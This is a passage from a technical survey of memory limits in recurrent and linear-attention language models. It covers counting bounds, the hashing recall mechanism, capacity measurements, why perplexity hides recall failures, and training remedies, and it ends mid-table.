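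*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) studies copying, in which a model reads a random string and must reproduce all of it. After reading, a model with a fixed-size memory is in one of |S| possible states, and each state leads to one output, so the model can copy at most |S| different strings. An alphabet of A tokens allows Aᴸ strings of length L, so the model fails on a random one with probability at least 1 − |S|/Aᴸ. For example, a random string of 300 letters carries 1,410 bits. A model with a 1,400-bit memory, less than 1% too small, can copy at most about one in 1,100 such strings. This limit holds for any number of parameters and any amount of computation, so a larger network with the same size of memory has the same limit.

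Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that copies very long strings. To find the next token, it looks up the earlier place where the last n tokens occurred and outputs the token that followed them. This can fail only if some run of n tokens occurs twice, which has a probability below L²/Aⁿ for a random string of L tokens drawn from an alphabet of size A. For 1,000 random letters and runs of six, that bound is 0.3%. The network's width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the string's length, but its cache grows in proportion to the length. The first theorem implies that no other design could copy with much less memory.

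Their training experiments are weaker evidence about capacity. Mamba models trained on strings of up to 50 tokens fell to zero accuracy almost as soon as the strings got longer, while transformers' accuracy declined gradually. But 100 random letters carry only 470 bits, which fit in fifteen 32-bit numbers, and the state of a 160-million-parameter Mamba model is far larger. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a model may have room for the text without learning to store it.

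Zhou (2026) shows in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* that no model can combine constant computation per token, a memory of constant size, and recall of a number of facts that grows in proportion to the length of the text. None of the 52 architectures Zhou classifies has all three properties.

Zhou presents this as a choice of any two out of three, but the counting argument is stricter. Under Zhou's definitions, the model answers from its final state alone, so a constant memory size rules out proportional recall even with unlimited computing time per token. Extra time helps only if the model can reread the text.

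### How a Mamba layer stores its pairs

The bounds show what no memory can do. To find out what an actual layer does, Koren and colleagues took apart small Mamba models that they had trained on MQAR. The mechanism has six steps:

1. An embedding turns each token into a vector of D numbers.
2. A short convolution, which combines each token with the one before it, puts every value side by side with its key.
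3. A further projection shortens the key to K numbers. (The paper calls this length N.)
4. As in linear attention, the layer adds the product of value and key, here a D × K grid, to its state.
5. When a key returns as a query, the layer shortens it in the same way and multiplies the state by it. The value stored under the matching key comes through at full strength, and all the other values come through faintly.
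6. The model compares the result with the vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary and outputs the closest.

Koren and colleagues describe this as a hash table, a data structure that gives each item a short code and uses the code as its address. Here the shortened keys serve as the codes. They work because a space has room for far more nearly perpendicular vectors than exactly perpendicular ones. The limit that Schlag and colleagues described, d perpendicular keys in d dimensions, applies only when the keys are exactly perpendicular. Two random vectors of length 1 with 128 entries each have a typical dot product of only 0.09. The number of dimensions needed to keep all dot products below a given size grows only with the logarithm of the number of vectors, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a classic result on such projections.

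MQAR is a favourable case for this scheme because its tokens have no meaning, so the model can spread their vectors out. In real text, names such as "Anna" and "Anne" may well get similar vectors, and the projection preserves that similarity.

The convolution is essential for recall. Koren and colleagues found that a simplified layer with only a convolution and a state reached nearly perfect recall, but failed completely without the convolution. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, found that adding a convolution raised recall accuracy by roughly 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, in both families of layers they tested. Older comparisons of Mamba with layers that lacked a convolution may therefore be weak evidence about their states.

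### The recall law

The hashing circuit leads to a formula for how often recall succeeds. When the model reads out a pair, the correct value gets a score of about 1. Each other pair in the state changes the score of a wrong value by a small random amount, the product of an overlap between keys (about 1/√K) and an overlap between values (about 1/√D). Since these amounts are as often negative as positive, they largely cancel. With N pairs, their sum has a typical size of

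σ = √(N / (KD))

The model must also beat the highest of all the wrong scores. Among V tokens, the highest is about σ√(2 ln V). The probability that the correct value wins is then approximately

p ≈ Φ(1/σ − √(2 ln V)) = Φ(√(KD/N) − √(2 ln V))

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. A more exact version replaces KD/N by KD/(aN + K). The factor a is 1 for a single query and about 5/4 for MQAR, where random padding between the queries sometimes looks like another pair and adds noise.

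For reliable recall, KD must therefore grow in proportion to N log V. Doubling the number of pairs doubles the state required. Increasing the vocabulary from a thousand tokens to a million also doubles it, because log V doubles.

The next table applies the more exact formula to MQAR with a state of 128 × 128 numbers and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens.

| Pairs in the text | Predicted recall | Pairs recalled |
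|---|---|---|
| 200 | 99% | 198 |
| 400 | 81% | 322 |
| 625 | 50% | 312 |
| 800 | 33% | 266 |
| 1,600 | 7% | 113 |

Past a certain point, storing more pairs reduces the number recalled as well as the percentage, because each new pair adds noise to all the others. A memory that stopped storing new pairs at that point would recall more.

Koren and colleagues trained models with many combinations of K and D, and the accuracies fell close to the predicted curve. They report the best of several training runs for each combination, so the results show what a layer can do rather than what training usually achieves. With large vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, accuracy dropped faster than the formula predicts. A complete Mamba layer, which includes the gates and other parts that the theory leaves out, followed a curve of the same shape, but the fitted value of *a* was roughly half as large.

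Adding layers works like enlarging the state. Recall stayed at about 38% whether the model had one layer with keys of 12 numbers, two layers with keys of 6, three layers with keys of 4, or four layers with keys of 3.

The paper also proves that every recurrent model needs a state that grows at least in proportion to N log V. The proof has a small gap because it applies Fano's inequality to the whole set of facts at once, and a model that answers 99% of questions correctly will often get at least one of many facts wrong. The fact-by-fact argument above closes the gap and gives the same rate of growth.

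Hashing therefore scales as well as any method could, but it uses little of the state's capacity. At 16 bits per number, the 128 × 128 state has 262,144 bits. A value from a vocabulary of 4,096 carries 12 bits, so the counting bound would allow almost 22,000 pairs. The formula predicts only 50% recall at 625 pairs. It does not include numerical precision because the errors come from overlap between pairs, not from rounding, so storing each number more precisely would raise the counting bound without improving this circuit's recall.

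### Capacity in trained layers

Lindqvist and Orvieto measured how many key-value pairs linear-attention layers can learn to recall. They trained small models on MQAR with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half of them values, and presented more pairs than the state could hold. With a state size S of 1,024 numbers, the models recalled close to 32 pairs, or S/32. Plain linear attention and DeltaNet also recalled near S/32 pairs when the state was a quarter of that size and when it was four times that size. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, plain linear attention recalled about S/36 pairs.

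State size affected recall much more than parameter count or the number of heads did. When Lindqvist and Orvieto held the state fixed and varied the model from 0.27 to 4.4 million parameters and from 1 to 16 heads, recall changed little in most configurations.

They then tested the rule at full scale. Each layer of their 340-million-parameter language models has 8 heads with 128 × 128 numbers each, so S is 131,072 and S/36 is roughly 3,600 pairs. They trained a single layer of this size on MQAR and gradually increased the number of pairs to 4,096 in a context of 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet recalled 3,442 of them (84%) and plain linear attention 3,018 (74%). The rule was off by about 5% for DeltaNet, although the state was 32 times larger than any used to derive the rule.

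The same researchers measured how well the model copied random tokens when they switched off writing to the state while it reproduced the string. We can use these results to estimate how much information each number in the state holds.

| Task and vocabulary | Numbers in the state per correct item | Bits per item | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQAR, 8,192 tokens | 32 | 12 | 0.38 |
| MQAR, 32,768 tokens | 36 | 14 | 0.39 |
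| MQAR, full-size DeltaNet layer, 32,000 tokens | 38 | 14 | 0.37 |
| Copying, 4,096 tokens | 30 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Copying, full-size plain linear-attention layer, 32,000 tokens | 35 | 15 | 0.43 |

The estimates are rough because they count only correct answers and ignore any information the state still holds about the others. But they agree closely, at about 0.4 bits per number in the state. Vocabulary size makes little difference because, under the recall law, a larger vocabulary raises the state needed per value by about the same factor as the bits in each value. If each number has 16 bits, the layers use about one fortieth of what the counting bound allows.

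At this rate, the 20 layers of such a language model could together hold around 40,000 seven-digit codes. Nobody has trained a model to do this, and the figure assumes that capacity adds up across layers as it did in Koren and colleagues' small models. A working language model must also use its state to track grammar, topic and other features of the text.

Two models with the same state size can have different capacities. In the full-size copying test with 4,096 tokens, plain linear attention reproduced 3,743 tokens, while Kimi Delta Attention reproduced only 1,988. Lindqvist and Orvieto traced the gap to Kimi Delta Attention's separate forgetting rates for the key's coordinates. In 44% of the coordinates, the learned rate erased at least half the contents with every new token, so nearly half of the state stored almost nothing for long. Ordinary text was easier to copy than random tokens,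 as the counting bound would suggest, because a predictable token carries less information.

### Overflow in pretrained models

Large recurrent language models recall far fewer facts than these figures suggest. In *Overflow Prevention Enhances Long-Context Recurrent LLMs*, Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model, between 15 and 160 random key-value pairs, followed by one key whose value it had to recall. They padded every text to 1,200 tokens, so only the number of pairs changed. With few pairs, the model answered slightly more than 80% of queries correctly. Accuracy fell as they added pairs, until the model could retrieve only a handful. They call this memory overflow.

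Koren and colleagues saw a similar decline in four pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They listed pairs of eight-letter keys and five-digit values in the prompt. Accuracy fell as the number of pairs grew at every model size, and the largest model retained the most.

Ben-Kish and colleagues attribute the overflow to limited capacity, but Falcon-Mamba's state looks large enough. They describe it as having 4,096 channels with 16 numbers each, or 65,536 numbers in total. If that is the state of one layer, the S/32 rule would give about 2,000 pairs per layer, more than ten times the largest number of pairs in the test. However, the rule comes from layers trained specifically for recall, and Falcon-Mamba was not trained on this task.

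A second experiment gives their view stronger, but still partial, support. Ben-Kish and colleagues trained two-layer Mamba models to retrieve up to 128 facts from 384 tokens. Models with larger states retrieved more facts, but none retrieved all 128. The smallest states, with 64 numbers per layer, were too small to hold 128 facts. The largest had 8,192 numbers per layer, enough for about 256 pairs by the S/32 rule, so something other than storage must have contributed to their failure.

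Overflow depends on how many facts share a state. Ben-Kish and colleagues split the text into chunks, processed each with a fresh state, and answered from the chunk that gave the most confident prediction. With this method, Falcon-Mamba's accuracy no longer fell as the number of facts grew. But the method uses the question to choose a chunk, so it no longer relies on a single fixed-size memory written in advance.

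### Cliff or slope?

Colaco and Lahjouji predict that recurrent models will hit a "hard accuracy cliff" at a number of keys proportional to state size. The evidence supports the proportionality but not the cliff, at least when testers score each lookup separately.

Even an ideal memory would become less accurate gradually as it stored more facts. For the memory of 10,000 bits and seven-digit codes, the lowest possible error rate is 10% with 500 codes, 53% with 1,000, 74% with 2,000 and 91% with 10,000. Real layers start to fail much earlier, but also gradually. In the hashing example, recall falls from 99% to 7% as the number of pairs grows eightfold. Lindqvist and Orvieto report that accuracy "declines smoothly" as they add pairs, and attribute the decline to growing interference.

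*Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) presents gradual decline as an advantage of such states over memories that delete whole entries. The advantage is doubtful for exact recall, because deletion leaves the remaining entries intact, whereas in an overloaded state every pair adds noise to all the others. The paper addresses overloading by adding a third dimension to enlarge the state.

Varying the state size instead of the number of pairs gives similar results. In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), the accuracy of gated linear attention rose steadily with state size, and more pairs required a larger state to reach 90% accuracy. Plain linear attention did poorly with 16 or 24 pairs at every state size tested, although it was among the best in Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiments. Their layers all include a short convolution, which may explain the difference.

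Scoring can make a gradual decline in recall look like a sudden drop. A copy counts as correct only if every token is right, so each missing bit of memory at least halves the highest possible success rate. Needle tests that require several items at once have a similar effect.

Recall accuracy can also collapse suddenly, sometimes for reasons other than a full memory. Boesch and Wee tested layers that could recall 32 pairs and whose accuracy declined gradually as the number of pairs grew. The accuracy of these layers fell to chance when they had to retrieve just 4 pairs scattered among distractors, at every text length and with every update rule tested. Training that gradually increased the distance between pairs and queries raised accuracy from 2% to 100% without changing the architecture. Four pairs cannot have filled a state that holds 32, so a sudden collapse with so few pairs points to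 a fault in training.

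## Why does average prediction stay good when exact recall fails?

A model can predict long books as well as a transformer with full attention and still usually fail to recall a specific number from the text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, called TTT-E2E. It retrieved a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens of text 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention.

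### A model that trains on its own input

TTT-E2E is a transformer with sliding-window attention that keeps training while it reads. It repeats four steps:

1. It reads about 1,000 tokens, with a window that covers the last 8,000.
2. It computes its loss on those tokens, which requires no outside labels because the text itself supplies each correct next token.
3. It takes one gradient step that lowers this loss and so changes some of its weights.
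4. It reads the next 1,000 tokens with the changed weights.

After 128,000 tokens, the model has taken about 128 such steps. Text outside the window can affect its predictions mainly through the changed weights, so these weights serve as a fixed-size memory. The only weights that change are in feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, without attention, in the last quarter of the network's blocks. Each of these blocks also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed to protect what the model learned before.

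Ordinary pretrained weights would be a poor starting point because they weren't trained for these updates, so Tandon and colleagues included the updates in training. Each training text goes through the four steps, and training adjusts the starting weights to lower the average loss over the text. In a toy model without attention that processed 128-token texts and updated its weights after every token, this brought the loss almost down to that of full attention. The updated weights can evidently carry information from earlier text.

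The largest model has 3 billion parameters. Tandon and colleagues trained it on 164 billion tokens, first in texts of 8,000 tokens and then in books, with a separate version for each length up to 128,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, it processes its input 2.7 times as fast as a model with full attention.

### Where the loss advantage comes from

TTT-E2E had a lower average loss than full attention at every context length tested. Models built on Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet fell further behind full attention as the texts got longer.

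Part of TTT-E2E's advantage over full attention does not come from memory. Tandon and colleagues found that TTT-E2E has lower loss than the full-attention model even in the first 1,000 tokens. At that point it has not yet taken a gradient step, and the two models perform the same computation with different weights. They suggest that a full-attention model's weights must suit every position in a long text, whereas TTT-E2E's weights need to suit only the next batch. The difference in loss is small near the end of the text.

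The model matches full attention at the end of 128,000 tokens with a window of only 8,000, and there is good evidence that the updates make this possible. In a version with 760 million parameters and 24 layers, the model fell behind full attention in loss as the texts grew longer when only the last one or three layers were updated, but not when six or twelve were. The benefit of longer text therefore depended on how much memory the model had.

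Average prediction quality over a whole text is a poor measure of how well a model uses distant context. Even the plain sliding-window model improved as texts grew to 32,000 tokens, although its window stayed the same. One likely reason is that a longer text has a smaller share of its tokens near the start, where there is little context.

Plotting the loss by position shows more clearly where a gain comes from. In *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers that pause after every 256 tokens to reprocess them and improve their cached keys and values. These models start with a higher loss than an ordinary transformer, but their loss relative to it drops sharply just after each pause. This timing links the gain to the improved cache, whereas the early lead of TTT-E2E has no such link to its memory.

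### Window length divided by context length

The compressed models' passkey scores follow the ratio w/L, where w is the length of the final window and L is the length of the text. A randomly placed passkey falls inside the window with probability w/L, so a model that finds every passkey inside the window and none outside it will score w/L.

| Context length (tokens) | 8K window ÷ context length | Sliding window only | Mamba-2 with window | Gated DeltaNet with window | TTT-E2E | Full attention |
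|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16K | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 32K | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 64K | 0.125 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 128K | 0.0625 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

If recall is perfect inside the window and r outside it, the expected score is w/L + (1 − w/L)r. For TTT-E2E, this gives an r within about 0.02 of zero at 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. At 16,000 tokens r is slightly negative, which suggests a few misses inside the window. The sliding-window model, which has no other memory, scores the same or slightly better. The changed weights therefore don't retain the passkey from distant text, though they may carry other information from it.

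The pattern also holds for harder needles. For a number hidden in an essay, TTT-E2E scored 0.43 at 16,000 tokens and 0.05 at 128,000. For a UUID, it scored 0.44 and 0.03 at those lengths, while full attention scored 0.64 at both.

Lack of space is an unlikely explanation. The 760-million-parameter version updates 88 million numbers, or about 1.4 billion bits at 16 bits each. A text of 128,000 tokens from the Llama 3 vocabulary takes at most 2.2 million bits to store. By the counting bound, this memory could hold the entire text hundreds of times over.

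*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) compares two models that are even more alike. Both have 1.3 billion parameters, the same architecture and a 512-token window, and both update a small network inside each layer after every 512 tokens. In one model, each token has its own settings for how strongly earlier updates persist and how fast old content fades. The other model averages these settings over each group of 512 tokens.

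| | LAMBADA perplexity | Passkeys found, 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window ÷ context length | – | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Averaged settings | 15.6 | 25.2% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 3.0% |
| Separate settings for each token | 15.8 | 95.6% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.6% |

The model that recalled nothing outside its window had slightly better perplexity on LAMBADA. LAMBADA passages are only a few sentences long and fit inside the window, so this score doesn't measure distant memory. A developer who looked only at this score would have chosen the model without long-range recall. The last row also shows that a fixed-size memory can keep a passkey far beyond the window, so TTT-E2E's scores don't show a general limit of test-time training.

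Even among memories that work, better perplexity can accompany worse recall. The same paper compares two designs for the small network inside each layer. The design with better perplexity on both language-modelling tests averaged 37.1% on three tasks that require finding facts in real documents, while the other averaged 43.6%. An ordinary transformer averaged 53.3%, despite having worse perplexity on both tests than the design that averaged 37.1%.

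### How little a failed lookup adds to the mean

Loss is an average over tokens, so the effect of a recall failure depends on how many tokens require recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto counted these in 16 million tokens of held-out web text by looking for tokens that complete a rare pair already seen in the same context. If an article has mentioned Marisol Quennell, a model that can look up that mention can easily predict "Quennell" after the next "Marisol". The pair had to be rare in the training corpus, with at most 1,250 occurrences in 10 billion tokens, so that the model was unlikely to know it already.

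Such completions made up 1.7% of the text. The four linear-attention models had a loss 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than softmax attention on these tokens. On all other tokens, the difference ranged from −0.02 to +0.04 nats. The table shows the two models with the lowest and highest differences on those other tokens. Its last four rows are a separate count of rare single tokens at their second mention.

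| Tokens | Share of text | DeltaNet compared with softmax | Kimi Delta Attention compared with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except completions of rare pairs | 98.3% | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| Completions, pair last seen up to 511 tokens back | 1.4% | +0.12 | +0.07 |
| Completions, 512 or more tokens back | 0.3% | +0.46 | +0.33 |
| Rare token after a new word, up to 511 tokens back | 0.10% | +0.14 | −0.11 |
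| Rare token after a new word, 512 or more tokens back | 0.02% | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Rare token after the same word, up to 511 tokens back | 0.08% | +0.22 | +0.13 |
| Rare token after the same word, 512 or more tokens back | 0.02% | +0.66 | +0.52 |

For Kimi Delta Attention, the deficit on completions adds 0.017 × 0.12 ≈ 0.002 nats to the average loss, and the advantage on all other tokens subtracts 0.983 × 0.02 ≈ 0.020 nats. The model therefore predicts better than softmax attention on average but is worse at recall. Even for the model with the largest deficit on completions, that deficit adds only 0.017 × 0.22 ≈ 0.004 nats.

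Total recall failure at long distances would barely raise the average loss either. Softmax attention has a loss of 5.79 nats on rare tokens at their first mention, when there is nothing to look up. If a model did that badly on every completion whose pair was at least 512 tokens back, its average loss would rise by less than 0.003 × 5.79 ≈ 0.017 nats. Kimi Delta Attention's advantage on other tokens would more than offset that.

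A single fact affects average loss even less. A model that has lost a five-digit passkey and must guess each digit has a total loss of 11.5 nats on the answer, or about 0.00009 nats per token when spread over 128,000 tokens. Tandon and colleagues treat differences of 0.001 nats as too small to be statistically significant, and a text would need about a dozen such failures to reach that level.

Researchers noticed the mismatch before they could explain it in this detail. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports that Llama 2, which can process only 4,096 tokens, had about the same perplexity as models with far longer windows. *Forgetting Curve* (2024) tested whether having read a passage helped Transformer-XL, the early segment-based model, reproduce it. Beyond about 1,000 tokens it did not, although the model's perplexity kept improving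 with much longer contexts. The paper concludes that perplexity measures short-range prediction. Another possible explanation is that the model still gained something from distant text that it could no longer copy.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, showed that perplexity can hide recall failures because it averages over all tokens. They had a model find a number in a long list and then write a sentence containing it. As the list grew, perplexity on the number closely tracked accuracy, but perplexity on the rest of the sentence was almost unrelated to it. Ordinary text has no marked answers, so to find the tokens that depend on distant context, they compared each token's probability given the full context with its probability given only a short stretch of recent text. In government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens gained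 more than 2 nats of log-probability from the full context, a more than sevenfold increase in probability.

One measure computes perplexity only on tokens that became much easier to predict with longer context and that the model then predicted well. It had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks (negative because lower perplexity is better). Ordinary perplexity on the same reports had no correlation with those scores. LongBench also includes summaries and other tasks that need little exact recall, so the new measure tracks general long-text ability and would not replace separate recall tests.

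### Exact cues expose the gap

The table of token losses also shows that linear attention does nearly as well as softmax attention when a rare token returns after a different word, even at a distance. But when the token returns after the same word as before, at least 512 tokens later, the loss is 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher across all four linear models than with softmax attention. They typically give the correct token only 43% to 59% of the probability that softmax attention gives it.

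When the preceding word has appeared earlier in the text, softmax attention can use it as an exact key to find that earlier occurrence and return the word that followed. A new preceding word provides no such key, so the best a model can do is raise the overall probability of words that have already appeared. A compressed memory can do this well because it only needs to record that a word has appeared, not where it appeared or what came before it.

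Ordinary questions can hide the difference. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave their small language models a document followed by one of two prompts to complete. One was the benchmark's own prompt, such as "The singer who played the Goblin King Jareth in the film 'Labyrinth' was". The other was the four words just before the answer in the document, in this case "Goblin King (played by". In the first three tasks in the table, the models answer questions about a text, and in the last two they extract fields from web pages and medical-device documents.

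| Task | Original prompt: softmax | Original prompt: Kimi Delta Attention | Four-word prefix: softmax | Four-word prefix: Kimi Delta Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 19.7% | 22.0% | 67.8% | 57.5% |
| TriviaQA | 44.0% | 42.7% | 83.6% | 69.8% |
| Natural Questions | 23.4% | 15.3% | 49.4% | 19.1% |
| SWDE (web pages) | 54.8% | 29.6% | 65.6% | 36.1% |
| FDA (device documents) | 52.7% | 9.5% | 70.2% | 10.5% |

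The two models look equally good on DROP and TriviaQA with the original prompts. Both improve greatly with the four-word prefix, and softmax attention is then ahead by 10 and 14 points. On the extraction tasks, softmax attention is far ahead with either prompt, probably because the original prompts there already contain an exact cue, such as "Measurand:", that also appears in the document just before the answer.

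Some correct answers come from general knowledge instead of the document. To rule this out, Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced every occurrence of the answer in the document with random words of the same length, so that "David Bowie" became "Syrup Check". With the original TriviaQA prompts, softmax attention gave the new answer 16.4% of the time and Kimi Delta Attention 14.4%. Each model gave the old answer almost as often, although it was no longer in the document. With the four-word prefix, softmax attention gave the new answer 73.8% of the time and Kimi Delta Attention 60.3%.

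The original questions did not reveal the gap because models of this size usually could not work out which sentence a question was about, so it made little difference how well they had stored the answer. A stronger model can turn a question into a suitable cue by itself, so its scores on ordinary questions should depend more on its memory. Equal scores on question-answering benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that two small models recall equally well.

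### What distant text contributes to prediction

Most tokens need little context. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, took tokens that a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters predicted correctly and confidently, then shortened the context to see how much it needed. For 75% to 80% of these tokens, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough, even in government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. The figure excludes tokens that the model got wrong with the full text, and it counts only whether the model's first choice was right. Reproducing the model's probabilities for other words as well often required more context.

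Distant text improves prediction by a small amount spread over many tokens. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024), Hu, Huang and colleagues measured the loss of three long-context models on six books. For Yi-6B, the loss fell from 2.105 nats with 2,000 tokens of context to 2.015 with 64,000. For the other two models, it fell by 0.085 and 0.108 nats. Doubling Yi-6B's context from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens improved prediction for 39.8% of tokens and worsened it for 35.4%. Prediction improved most for nouns and adjectives, and it also improved for tokens when the added text repeated the phrase they belonged to.

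If a model forgot everything more than 2,000 tokens back, its loss on these books would thus rise by only about 0.1 nats, or 4% to 5%, but its score on a passkey test at 64,000 tokens would fall from near 100% to about 3%. Hu and colleagues also found that models became more confident with longer context whether or not they were right, so even the small improvement in loss may overstate how much they learned from the distant text.

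### Repetition protects information

The general features of a text recur throughout it. A sea story mentions ships, weather and ports on almost every page. Its characters keep their names and manner of speaking, and the effects of one event come up in many later scenes. Even if the memory loses the original passage, the recent window usually contains enough to infer the topic and style.

Information repeated throughout a text can survive heavy loss. Suppose 1,100 words in a novel each hint at whether the story takes place at sea or on land, and each hint is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. A memory that keeps a random 1% of the words will have about 11 hints left, and the majority of 11 hints will be right 92% of the time. A door code that occurs once in the same novel has a 1% chance of being kept.

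Repetition can make a pair much easier to recall from a recurrent state. Under the recall law of Koren and colleagues, a state of 128 × 128 numbers with 1,600 pairs returns the right value for a given pair only 7% of the time. If the text repeats that pair once, plain addition doubles the strength of its stored value, while the interference from other pairs stays the same. Extending the formula to this case gives about 80% recall for the pair, and over 99% if it appears three times. This assumes that every mention produces the same key, which natural text does not guarantee.

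TTT-E2E also favours repeated information. Each update averages the gradients of about 1,000 tokens. Patterns that recur in many of them push the weights in the same direction, and do so again in later batches. A code pushes the weights only once. That push may be large because the code is surprising, but later updates can undo it, and nothing in the following text restores it. Tandon and colleagues attribute the needle results to compression, which "leaves out seemingly irrelevant details, such as the target string". Forgetting such details raises the average loss very little.

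Colaco and Lahjouji make the same distinction in terms of information, separating repetitive prose, which compresses well, from tasks whose answers carry many bits, which do not. But a short answer can be lost just as easily if the text gives it only once. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026), a paper on memory for AI assistants, lists exact values, negations, units, timestamps and rejected options as details that compression tends to drop. For example, losing the word "not" reverses the meaning of a contract clause, even though the word carries little information on average.

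Written summaries lose similar details. In an example from *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026), a user tells an assistant to "use type hints everywhere" when writing code. The summary records a preference for a consistent code style with type hints, which keeps the topic but omits where the hints must go. Kyrkewood (2026), in *The Sleeping Agent*, found that summaries of long conversations kept relationships and events but dropped dates and times. The prompt used to write those summaries caused the loss, so a different prompt might have kept the dates.

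### Gist and exact wording in people

People also usually remember the gist of what they read longer than the exact wording. Tandon and colleagues begin their paper with the example of someone who attended a first lecture on machine learning years ago and may have forgotten the lecturer's opening word but still benefits from the intuition. They liken the sliding window to short-term memory and the changing weights to long-term memory.

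Forgetting details need not be a defect, since a reader who could recall every word of a novel equally easily would gain little for most purposes. *From Gist to Verbatim* (2026), a study of how an image-generating model memorises a single picture, suggests that gist and exact recall can be stages of one process. The model first stores what its existing knowledge makes easy to reconstruct, and only later the remaining detail. Similarly, a language model that already knows many sea stories needs to store very little to continue another one, but its general knowledge doesn't help it recall a door code. The parallel is limited because the image model trains on one picture repeatedly, while a language model usually reads a text once.

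The analogy with people fails in more important ways. Someone who expects to need a phone number can repeat it or write it down, and often knows when they have forgotten it. TTT-E2E has no step that sets aside a number for later use, and a recurrent state can return a wrong number with no sign of error, as in the example of Anna and Anne. People also seem to use distant text differently. Hu and colleagues argue that human readers rarely draw on distant details except where an author has set up a later event, whereas language models use distant text to make small adjustments to a large share of their predictions.

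A low loss does not establish that a model has kept the "gist" of a text, since that word also suggests understanding. A model can lower its loss by learning an author's vocabulary, spelling and sentence length without following the plot. Only tests of reasoning can show whether it can still reason about a text after compressing it.

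## Is the memory too small, or is it not trained to recall?

A recurrent model that cannot recall a telephone number may have too small a state to hold it, or it may not have learned to store such numbers and look them up. Researchers can test these explanations by changing only the training and keeping the state the same size. Training aimed at recall should help if the state has room to spare, but no training can make the model recall more than its state can hold. Lindqvist and Orvieto ran this test on their 340-million-parameter language models.

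### Copying a passage just read

Each model received a passage of web text followed by the same passage again, and was scored on how often it correctly predicted the next token of the second copy. After each prediction, the model received the correct token whether or not it had been right (teacher forcing), so many tokens were predictable from the preceding words of the second copy alone. DeltaNet got about 50% of them right without the first copy, so a model that remembers nothing of the passage would score roughly 50%.

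With passages of 2,048 tokens, softmax attention scored 95.4% and DeltaNet scored 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet fell back to near 50%, so reading the passage beforehand barely helped it. Softmax attention fell to 33% at that length because the second copy ran past the 4,096-token window used in training.

Lindqvist and Orvieto then trained both models on copying passages of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. DeltaNet's accuracy at 4,096 tokens rose to 99.8% with the same state size, so a lack of memory capacity cannot have caused its earlier failure. On passages longer than those used in training, softmax attention's accuracy dropped to 3% at 8,192 tokens, while DeltaNet's declined gradually to 62% at 16,384. Further training on longer passages brought DeltaNet to 98% at 16,384 tokens and 77% at 32,768.

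The extra training on copying also reduced DeltaNet's next-token accuracy on text without an earlier copy from 49.4% to 22.4%, which would make it useless as a language model. Copying may take up memory that ordinary prediction needs. A simpler explanation is that the model unlearned ordinary prediction because the extra training consisted only of copying. Milder training, which keeps ordinary text in the training data, can help decide between the two explanations.

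### Two changes to ordinary training

Only 1.7% of tokens in web text complete a rare pair from earlier in the text, so ordinary training rarely rewards looking one up. More of the same training may not help. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026), which proposes another form of attention, reports that a 77-million-parameter model trained on five times as many tokens had a lower loss but was worse at recalling rare pairs at every distance.

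As their first remedy, Lindqvist and Orvieto copied spans averaging 64 tokens to later sentence boundaries in the same training text, until copies made up about 10% of it. This raised the share of rare-pair completions from 1.7% to 2.86%.

The second remedy gives more weight to tokens that distant context helps to predict. An extra pass over the text, with windows of at most 512 tokens, gives each correct token yᵢ a short-context probability. The weight depends on how much the full context improves on it:

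Δᵢ = log p_full(yᵢ) − log p_short(yᵢ)

wᵢ = min(e^Δᵢ, 5) if Δᵢ > 1, and otherwise wᵢ = 1

loss = −Σᵢ wᵢ log p_full(yᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ

If the full context raises a token's probability from 10% to 30%, Δ is 1.1 and the token counts three times. A rise from 15% to 30% falls below the threshold, so the token counts once. A rise from 5% to 30% would give a weight of six, which the formula caps at five. Tokens with fewer than 128 tokens of short context always count once, since almost any extra context would help them.

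An earlier version without the threshold gave similar recall but raised the loss on unseen text by 0.087 nats instead of 0.033. The method is also limited because it gives a token extra weight only if the model already uses the distant context to predict it. If the model does not yet have that skill, repeated sentences can provide easy practice.

In most runs, Lindqvist and Orvieto applied the remedies only during the last fifth of training, without adding tokens or training steps. The table shows results for Kimi Delta Attention, the strongest of their four linear models. The extraction score is the average of the web-page and medical-device tasks, and the question-answering score is the average of four benchmarks, all with the original prompts.

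| Model and training | Extraction | Question answering | Mean perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
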